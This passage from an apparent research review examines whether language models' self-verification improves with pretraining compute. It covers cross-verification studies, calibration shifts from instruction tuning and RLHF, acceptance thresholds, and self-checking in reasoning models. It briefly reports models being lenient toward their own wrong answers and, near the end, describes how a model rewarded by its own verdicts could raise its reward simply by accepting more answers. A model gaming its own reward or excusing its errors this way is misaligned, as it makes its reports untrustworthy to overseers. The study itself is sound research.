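Giving different verifiers the same answers isolates judgement more cleanly. Song and colleagues did this with the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 base models, having each model check the answers of every other model in its family. They used the rank-filtered multiple-choice check and the mark out of 10.

The gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute when the generator was held fixed. Every verifier in this comparison judged the same answers, so neither the base rate nor the room for improvement can explain the growth. This result is better evidence than the self-verification trend for the claim that larger models are better judges.

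With the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator's compute increased. Song and colleagues attribute this to errors that are harder to detect. The changing base rate may also contribute, since the table shows the absolute gap falling once accuracy passes a certain level. This plausibly explains part of the decline for Qwen-2, where accuracy runs from 26% to 82%. It fits Llama-2 less well, where accuracy runs from 12% to 48%. In that range, a verifier only slightly better than chance should produce a wider gap as accuracy rises, so the shrinking gap points to errors that are harder to detect.

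In self-verification, a larger model is a better verifier, but it also has to check a stronger generator's answers. These two effects change the absolute gap in opposite directions, which could explain why Song and colleagues found no clear trend in it across models.

Cross-verification removes differences in the answers being judged, but the verifiers may still differ in ways other than compute, such as their training text or how well they follow the checking instructions. The evidence also comes from only seven models, three from Llama-2 and four from Qwen-2.

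### Whether stronger models make subtler mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the same kind in *Variation in Verification*. They had each of 15 instruction-tuned models judge answers from all 15. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. To compare false positive rates fairly, they used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once.

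Stronger generators' errors were much harder to catch. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all the verifiers, and also on knowledge questions and reasoning questions in ordinary language.

Zhou and colleagues then used another language model to look for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, in the generators' solutions. These errors became rarer as the generators became more capable. In the examples they examined by hand, a strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looked sound.

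Right answers change too, because a stronger model solves harder problems. Verifiers recognised right answers less reliably on hard problems, apparently because they often solve the problem themselves and compare. When their own solution is wrong, they may reject a right answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of these mistaken rejections contained an error in the verifier's own solution. A model that starts solving hard problems therefore adds right answers that are difficult to confirm, which can lower its verification score.

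Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over the same set of generators, verifiers that were better at solving problems also had higher balanced accuracy. The relation was close to linear on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. The study compared verifiers by problem-solving ability, not compute. The models came from several developers and had different post-training, so the results don't show how much of their solving or verifying ability came from pretraining.

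A verifier's false positive rate can rise without the verifier becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from more capable generators on three sets of programming problems. For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar attributes this to how the threshold is calibrated. If scores rise generally, more wrong answers pass a fixed threshold even though the ranking stays the same.

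This could account for part of what Zhou and colleagues observed. Their verifiers gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and accepted more right answers and more wrong ones as generators improved. A verifier that had merely become more lenient would do the same. Balanced accuracy cannot show whether leniency is the cause, because a badly placed threshold lowers it even if the ranking of answers is unchanged. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but computing it would require a score for each answer.

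Post-training can make wrong answers more convincing without any change in pretraining compute. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through the stages of post-training. At each stage, three other language models judged the answers, first without their explanations and then with them. Zhu and colleagues grouped the answers by whether they were right and whether the judges had assessed them correctly without the explanation, so that easy and hard cases counted equally.

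After instruction tuning, the developers had applied direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. On GSM8K, the raters accepted some of Tulu's wrong answers when they saw no explanation. With the explanation, they rejected 71.7% of these answers before preference training and 60.2% after it. Among the wrong answers they had already rejected without the explanation, the share they still rejected after reading it fell from 87.2% to 82.4%. This second share fell for both models on all four benchmarks, and the first fell in six of the eight cases.

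Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent, which removes cues to error. But Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 66% to 82% at the same stage, so the easier mistakes may have disappeared, leaving errors on harder questions. However, the raters also became more willing to accept right answers they had previously doubted, which fits the explanations having become more persuasive.

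Zhu and colleagues also compared models of different strength. When three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, the raters caught 47% to 60% of the wrong answers that had first fooled them. For four much stronger models, they caught 7% to 22%. But strong models make very few errors on such an easy benchmark, and some of those may be faults in the answer key. The pattern also has exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick answered 90% of the harder MATH500 problems correctly, and by this measure its errors were easier to catch than those of the small models.

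### Answers that resemble the verifier's own

Lu and colleagues examined whether it matters which model wrote the answer. They calculated a verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. It estimates how much a system would improve if it kept sampling answers until the verifier accepted one. They checked this estimate by resampling with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted and observed gains agreed more closely as the number of attempts grew.

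Across 21 post-trained models and nine sets of tasks, verification accuracy rose with model size and with the verifier's own skill at solving problems, but the gain from self-verification did not. More skilled models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of those from other models in the same family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

The base rate, or the share of judged answers that are correct, helps to explain why accuracy and gain diverge. When a stronger model verifies its own answers, it has more correct ones to accept, which raises accuracy but leaves less to gain. Across families, each verifier judged answers from much the same mix of solvers, so the base rate varied less, and gains were also largest in this setting. Judgement may therefore improve with model strength even when self-verification shows no benefit, but Lu and colleagues also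 suspect that reasoning models gain little because they already check their work while solving.

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifiers are more lenient toward solutions that resemble their own. They represented the meaning of each solution as a vector and measured the average similarity between the solutions of each pair of models. The 12 models gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across families, the gain from verification also fell as similarity increased. Within families, the gains were too small to show a strong relation.

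Similarity could partly be a proxy for model strength, since strong models may write similar solutions and also make errors that are hard to detect. A second analysis reduces this concern by mostly comparing verifiers that judged the same solver's answers. It measured similarity by the probability that the verifier assigned to the solver's text, then subtracted each solver's average over all verifiers. Verifiers more similar to the solver still accepted more of its wrong answers, but some verifiers may be more lenient in general.

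*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, tests that possibility. Every model judged its own answers and every other model's, without being told which model had written them. A regression then separated three influences on whether a verifier accepts a wrong answer: the verifier's general leniency, how convincing the generator's errors are to all verifiers, and any extra acceptance when the verifier and generator are the same model. The extra acceptance remained after the regression accounted for the other two influences.

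A model's leniency towards its own errors lowers its self-verification scores, but it distorts the trend with compute only if it changes as models grow. Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that this leniency increases with problem-solving skill, at least among post-trained models. If larger models are more lenient for this reason, self-verification tests will understate how much their judgement has improved.

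## How instruction tuning and RLHF shift a model's confidence

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often raise a model's confidence in all its answers, right or wrong, which can also make it more lenient. The size of this shift varies with the training recipe and model size, so it can create or hide a trend with compute among released models.

### Why post-training raises confidence

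Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards real frequencies. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that gives A the probability p has an average loss of

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to the meaning of whole answers. If a model put 70% on its favourite answer but was right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from that answer would lower its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left, and they assume that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

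Supervised instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on far fewer examples. Each prompt usually comes with one written response, and training pushes the probability of every token in that response towards 1. The sharper probabilities carry over to questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) propose that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less diverse, which a theoretical bound links to calibration error on unfamiliar data. The bound needs strong statistical assumptions, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

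An experiment with softer targets supports the simpler explanation. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned base models with the usual targets and again with label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all possible tokens. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice test in 42 languages. Ordinary tuning on the OpenHermes dataset raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 0.051 to 0.317. Smoothing prevented this loss of calibration, leaving the ECE at 0.044, and accuracy was 37% either way.

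The same dataset had a much smaller effect on two larger models, raising ECE from 0.023 to 0.071 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.041 to 0.053 in Mistral 7B. On a second test, Mistral's ECE fell slightly. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason for the difference. But if tuning generally harms calibration more in small models, giving every model identical post-training would not remove the confound, because calibration would still improve more steeply with size in the tuned models than in their base versions.

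Preference training changes the objective itself. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human judgements of which responses are better, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the earlier example, a model that answers A with probability p has an expected reward of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1. The model earns most by always giving its best guess, and its probabilities stop reflecting how often that guess is right.

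Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the shift in confidence, but not necessarily by much. In the standard version, which Song and colleagues give as one way to carry out self-improvement, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose answers A and B have starting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and expected rewards of the same values. With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B rise from 2.3 to about 127, which gives A a probability of 99%.

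*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. The last was much worse calibrated than the other two. This seems to conflict with the large effect of supervised tuning on Gemma 2, but Huang and colleagues also found only a small effect on Mistral 7B, so the base model may explain the difference.

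The chat format also shifts the model's confidence. A chat template marks each message as the user's or the assistant's, and instruction tuning teaches the model to write the assistant's part. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer to an MMLU question in the assistant's turn and in the user's turn, and asked the model in each case whether it was correct. P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

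The researchers call this "ownership bias", but they supplied every answer option in this test, so a model could show the bias without recognising its own work. The answer's position in the conversation was enough to produce it.

The bias in P(True) was smaller in the larger model of each family, most clearly in Gemma 3, where it fell from 31 points at 4 billion parameters to 16 at 27 billion. When the models instead stated their confidence as a percentage, the bias grew with size in two of the three families. How the bias affects a compute trend therefore depends on how researchers ask for the verdict. Putting the answer into a fresh user prompt, as many self-verification studies do, should avoid most of the bias.

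### Early findings with RLHF

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. Applying a temperature means dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With two possible replies, "True" and "False", a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.95 into 0.76 and 0.05 into 0.24, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The same constant worked on several tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly made the probabilities more extreme and left the information in them intact.

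OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a similar change in a much larger model. On part of MMLU, the ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Developers have since largely stopped publishing such figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from models whose developers have released both the base and the post-trained weights.

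### Base and post-trained versions of the same model

Comparing a model's base and instruction-tuned versions holds pretraining compute fixed, so any difference in confidence comes from post-training or from the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made this comparison for six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They tested each base model with a plain prompt, then tested its tuned version, first with the same prompt and then with its chat template.

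On MMLU, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The rise in ECE from tuning alone ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 points for Gemma 3 4B.

Those figures describe the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. The same study measured P(True), which is closer to self-verification. Each model judged all four options of every question, so all the models assessed the same answers, and exactly one in four was right. The table gives the ECE and the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better for both. The figures for the instruct models use the chat template.

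| Model | Base ECE | Instruct ECE | Base Brier | Instruct Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

Every instruct model is worse calibrated than its base version, and in every family the larger instruct model is better calibrated than the smaller one. Among the base models, calibration improves with size in Llama and Qwen3, but in Gemma the smaller model has the lower ECE. An analyst who saw only the instruct models would miss this and conclude that calibration improves strongly with size in Gemma.

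The Gemma base models have low ECE, but that does not make them good verifiers. A verifier that answered "25%" every time would have an ECE of zero, because a quarter of the options are right, and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma 3 4B's Brier score is 0.188, which is no better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that, in general, predicting the overall accuracy for every question pushes ECE towards zero.

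The Brier scores support the compute claim more than the ECE does. They improve with size in all three base families, and in Llama 3.1 the error falls from slightly above that of the constant guess to about half of it. Every model judged the same options, so the larger Llama model's better score cannot come from having more right answers to accept. The Qwen3 pair is weaker evidence about compute because the 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts design that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

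For each question, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence, without asking the model for a verdict on any answer. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on four sets of open-ended mathematics and factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

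Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, which Nakkiran and colleagues used as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, but they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when only a weak plurality of the samples agreed on it, as was often the case.

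The result does not apply directly to self-verification, where the model assesses an existing answer. Nakkiran and colleagues note that studies with multiple-choice questions, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, found better calibration in larger base models. Whether calibration improves with the size of a base model therefore depends on the kind of confidence researchers measure.

### A trend that post-training creates

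*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) gives the clearest example of a trend that exists only after post-training. It evaluates base and instruct models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Confidence here is the probability of the option the model chooses.

The last column of the table is the instruct model's accuracy plus its ECE. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so this sum equals its average confidence.

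| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Instruct accuracy | Instruct ECE | Implied instruct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 0.07 | 14.2% | 0.66 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 0.02 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 0.06 | 28.1% | 0.33 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 0.04 | 32.8% | 0.47 | 80% |
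| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 0.06 | 37.7% | 0.19 | 57% |

The Gemma base models have low expected calibration error (ECE), with no clear trend across model sizes. In the instruct versions, ECE falls steadily from 0.66 to 0.48 as size increases. On a chart of only the instruct models, this would look like calibration improving with scale.

From 4 billion parameters up, the instruct models' average confidence stays between 93% and 96% while accuracy rises from 30% to 48%, so their calibration error shrinks only because the larger models are right more often. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model that is always fully confident has a calibration error of 1 minus its accuracy, which is the maximum for an overconfident model. Among overconfident models, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond the effect of this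 maximum. The three larger Gemma instruct models are all close to it.

The other benchmarks in the full results show the same pattern. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the ECE of the Gemma instruct models fell from 0.48 at 4 billion parameters to 0.30 at 27 billion. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On both tests, the base models had their lowest error at 12 billion parameters and were about equally well calibrated at 4 and 27 billion.

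Qwen2.5 shows no such fall on MMLU-Pro. Its instruct models become more confident as they grow, which offsets the gain in accuracy. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, ECE fell on BBH but rose on GPQA. The Gemma trend therefore does not hold for all instruct models, as one would expect if it depends on the post-training recipe.

ECE can also differ more between recipes than between sizes. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are close in size, yet their ECEs differ by 0.26, while ECE falls by only 0.16 from Gemma 3 4B to 27B. In a chart that mixed developers, the slope could depend mainly on which developers' models were at each end.

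Hu and colleagues also varied the amount of post-training directly, by averaging the weights of a base model with those of its instruct version. For Gemma 3 12B, ECE on MMLU-Pro rose with every increase in the instruct model's share, from 0.024 for the base model to 0.265 for an even mixture and 0.533 for the instruct model. Accuracy barely changed, and the even mixture, at 44%, was slightly more accurate than either original model. All these models share the same pretraining, so post-training accounts for the whole range of ECE, which is wider than any difference between model sizes in the table.

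### Shifted scores, rankings and thresholds

A shift in confidence that doesn't change how the answers rank leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a model can become less calibrated without getting worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Such a shift does change which answers pass a fixed acceptance threshold. Suppose post-training turns each score s into h(s), where a higher s always gives a higher h(s). An answer passes a cut-off τ when h(s) ≥ τ, or equivalently when s ≥ h⁻¹(τ), so post-training has the same effect as moving the cut-off on the original scores to h⁻¹(τ). If it multiplies all log-odds by 2.5, the reverse of the temperature correction, a cut-off of 0.8 accepts every answer that originally scored at least 0.64, while a cut-off of 0.5 accepts the same answers as before. If post-training instead adds 2 to all log-odds, making "True" more likely for every answer, a cut-off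 of 0.5 accepts every answer that originally scored at least 0.12.

A quantile threshold, such as one that keeps the top 30% of answers to each question, keeps the same answers after the shift. Because the threshold works within each question, this holds even if confidence shifts more on some questions than on others.

The choice of threshold also strongly affects the trend with compute in base models. Song and colleagues report results with both a fixed and a quantile filter for the multiple-choice check on GSM8K. The fixed filter keeps answers that score at least 0.7, and the quantile filter keeps those above the 70th percentile for the question. The figures are absolute gaps in percentage points.

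| Family | Fixed, smallest model | Fixed, 70B | Quantile, smallest model | Quantile, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B and 70B) | 0.10 | 4.77 | 2.33 | 5.14 |
| Llama-3 (8B and 70B) | −0.50 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 5.06 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) | −2.25 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 6.88 |

With the fixed cut-off, the large models gain about 5 points from checking their answers and the small ones gain nothing. With the quantile cut-off, the small models gain too, and the difference between the two Llama-3 sizes disappears. Dividing the gain by the room left for improvement restores some of the trend. In Llama-3, this relative gap rises from 9.6% for the small model to 18.1% for the large one with the quantile cut-off, compared with −0.9% to 16.7% with the fixed one. About half of the apparent gain from scale in Llama-3 therefore depends on where the scores lie relative to the cut-off.

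Quantile filters also have weaknesses. They discard the same share of answers whether a model got a question entirely right or entirely wrong, so a model gains nothing by recognising that all its answers are wrong. They also fail when the ranking is poor, as with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, whose answers became 2 points less accurate after filtering. Finally, they need scores that differ. In the base models that Song and colleagues examined, the most common score was already 10 out of 10. If post-training raised the remaining 8s and 9s to 10, the ties would erase part of the ranking.

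Real post-training may not preserve the order of the scores either. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added the chat template to the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of P(True) rose only from 0.074 to 0.113, but the Brier score rose from 0.103 to 0.183. The larger rise in the Brier score suggests that the verdicts also became worse at separating right from wrong options. An AUROC for each condition would show whether they did, but the study reports only calibration error, Brier scores and average confidence.

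### The gap in chat models

Song and colleagues repeated part of their main experiment on post-trained models, testing Qwen-1.5-Chat and Llama-2-Chat on GSM8K and Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. The relative gap did not rise consistently with pretraining compute in either Qwen family. It did rise in Llama-2-Chat, but that family has only three sizes.

In Qwen-1.5-Chat, even accuracy did not rise steadily with model size. Song and colleagues also note that some recent models, such as Llama 3.1, already went through a form of self-improvement during fine-tuning, so a further round of self-checking may improve them less.

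Uneven post-training may thus be hiding a real effect of compute. Alternatively, the trend in base models may have partly reflected how well each model handled the checking prompt, and instruction tuning may have evened out those differences. The chat results fit both explanations, but they show that the trend in base models cannot be assumed to hold for the finished models people use.

### Whether base models solve the problem

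Using base models removes the confidence shifts that instruction tuning and RLHF cause. However, small base models may score low because they fail to follow the checking instructions, which would make the slope too steep.

Some of Song and colleagues' figures support the objection. When Llama-2 7B wrote out a justification and a yes-or-no verdict, filtering improved its GSM8K accuracy by only 0.16 points. Ranking its answers by the probability of the word "Correct", which requires no written reply, improved accuracy by 2.33 points. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained 0.21 points with the first method and 4.59 with the second. Both models had some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but the written check failed to elicit it.

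Other evidence suggests that instruction following explains less of the difference among larger base models. Hu and colleagues tested their models on IFEval, which measures compliance with explicit instructions such as a minimum length. The Gemma 3 base models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all scored between 19% and 21%. However, IFEval gives no worked examples. Song and colleagues put four in every prompt, and a larger model may learn more from them.

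Testing the base and instruct versions of each model at every size would be more informative than testing base models alone. If a small base model lacks only the ability to follow instructions, its instruct version should show a clear gap. In Song and colleagues' Sudoku results, instruction tuning raised the gap of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 17.0 to 23.0 points, with little change in how many puzzles it solved. The gap of the 7-billion-parameter model was practically zero in both versions (−0.07 before tuning and 0.13 after).

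On this task, instruction tuning did not reveal a hidden ability in the smaller model, and it helped the larger model more. But the 7-billion-parameter model solved only about 2% of the puzzles, which left few correct answers for its filter to select. The same comparison on GSM8K would be a fairer test of the objection, because small models solve more of those problems. Even then, the base models might already show some effects of instruction tuning, because some developers include instruction data in pretraining.

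## How training for reasoning and checking changes self-verification

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, and these "reasoning models" often re-examine their work without being asked. Developers can also train a model directly to judge its own answers. Both kinds of training come after pretraining, so they change self-verification without changing pretraining compute.

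### Rewards for right answers and right verdicts

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm, GRPO, then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

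Although the reward does not score checking directly, the update makes checks more common if solutions that include them end in the right answer more often. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) stress in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that the algorithm cannot reinforce checks if the model never writes any.

Developers can train judgement directly by keeping the algorithm and changing the task. The model receives a problem and one of its own solutions, and earns the reward when its verdict on the solution matches the program's.

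### Post-trained models as judges of their own answers

Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% in Qwen2.5 and 35.4% in Qwen3. When judging their own answers, the post-trained models rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. They became better at judging answers from other model families, especially in Qwen3.

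The gain falls partly because a model that already gets most answers right has fewer errors to filter out. The smaller number of errors cannot explain the higher false positive rate, which is measured only on wrong answers. Post-training may have made the models more lenient, or it may have removed their obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. The results on answers from other model families are a better test of judgement, because the base and post-trained versions judge nearly the same answers.

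The comparison shows the effect of post-training as a whole at a fixed level of pretraining compute, not the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Lu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to GRPO, but post-training also includes instruction tuning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) classify Qwen3-8B as a distilled model, meaning that it learned to reason from another model's outputs.

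### Checking while solving

Reasoning models may gain little from a separate check because they already check while solving. To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the solutions of 21 post-trained models for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Llama3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from a separate check, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing.

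Four model families are a small sample, and a keyword is a crude sign of checking. The word "wait" counts even if the model re-examines nothing. The method also misses checks that the model doesn't put into words. For example, in a study by Gandhi and colleagues, a small Qwen model learned a number puzzle through reinforcement learning. At first it commented on failed attempts, but later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the answer.

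Pretraining compute is unlikely to explain why the DeepSeek models in this comparison check their work far more often than Qwen2.5 and gain far less from a second check. They are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model, so they start from much the same pretraining as Qwen2.5.

Newer model families tend to have both more pretraining compute and more reasoning training, so reasoning training can confound tests of whether the generation-verification gap grows with compute. Self-verification gains could fall across releases even if compute still helped. If the same models judged other families' answers, reasoning training would instead push the gains up across releases.

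Lu and colleagues note that their findings appear to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, and point out that the earlier study used older model families. It also used base models, which had not yet been trained for reasoning and checking.

### Lost ability or earlier checking

A smaller gain from self-verification could mean that a model has become worse at judging answers, or that it now catches its mistakes while solving. To tell these apart, researchers could test the model before and after training on the same set of answers, half of them wrong, and compare its AUROC. The AUROC would fall if the model had become worse at judging, but would hold steady if it had only started checking its work while solving, even as the gain on its own answers fell.

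Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen2.5 instruct models to solve mathematics problems, then had the versions from before and after training judge the same solutions from a DeepSeek model. Judging accuracy rose by 0.4 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 4.6 in the 3-billion one and rose by 4.4 in the 7-billion one. Training had no consistent effect on accuracy across the three models, although accuracy alone can hide a change in leniency.

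If a reasoning model now checks its work while solving a problem, its final answers should be better than its first ones. Kang and colleagues measured this in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find each point where a solution reached an answer. Over 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first ones.

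That looks too small to replace a separate check. But filtering improved the accuracy of Song and colleagues' Qwen base models on GSM8K by only 2 to 3 points, so corrections of this size could already provide much of the gain from a second check. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. A more direct experiment would have a reasoning model judge its first and final answers in separate prompts. If the model had already caught the errors it could recognise, filtering should help the first answers more than the final ones.

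Models also recheck intermediate steps before they reach an answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label these rechecks in solutions from Qwen3-8B and found that 85–95% confirmed the earlier step. Roughly a third of all steps were reflections, and 40–58% of those were rechecks. A solution of 100 steps would then have 13 to 19 rechecks, and between one and three of them would correct something. Most long solutions could therefore contain a repaired mistake even though few rechecks correct anything.

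Checking during training can also improve generation. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two instruct models on solutions cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on solutions with six answers gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later corrections for only 0.3. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar effect with reinforcement learning. Its generator revised answers using a verifier's feedback and was rewarded only for the last version, yet its first attempts improved as well.

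Stated confidence gives further evidence against a general loss of ability. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer a question and then rate their confidence. They compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained model. The two were about equally accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions (71.8% and 72.7%), but the reasoning model had a lower calibration error (0.042 against 0.129) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 against 0.769). On a second factual set, the reasoning model was less accurate but had better calibration and AUROC.

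Reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of Yoon and colleagues' 36 comparisons. That total needs some caution because the paper's tables give identical figures for two of the six reasoning models. Instruct models also improved when examples in the prompt showed them how to explore alternatives and double-check. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from reasoning longer before giving a rating, which does not need new training.

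Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the answer it had just reached was right. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH for a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B, but did much worse on the ordinary instruct version. Long reasoning may have strengthened the internal signal of correctness, but the activations also follow a long text in which the model may have written down its doubts. The probe is also a trained classifier, so its success does not mean the model would judge its answer correctly if asked.

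The evidence favours the explanation that training changes what is left to check, rather than weakening the model's judgement in general. It does not rule out that training also makes a model more lenient towards its own work, which would also fit the higher false positive rates that Lu and colleagues report. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes one way that training could cause this leniency. When a model earns rewards from its own verdicts, an update can raise the measured reward just by making the model accept more answers. A program that checks answers against a known solution removes that incentive.

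### Training a model to judge its own answers

Chen and colleagues used such a program to train the same three Qwen2.5 models only to judge solutions. At each step, the model solved a batch of problems and the program marked the solutions. The researchers discarded malformed solutions and problems that the model never got right. From the rest, they chose varied problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and rewarded the model for judging the solutions correctly. The comparison models were also trained for 1,000 steps, but were rewarded for solving problems.

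The table gives accuracy in per cent. Judging accuracy is measured on the same DeepSeek solutions as before, and solving accuracy is averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. The last column gives results from training that alternated between the two tasks.

| Qwen2.5 instruct model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Solving, trained on both |
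|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

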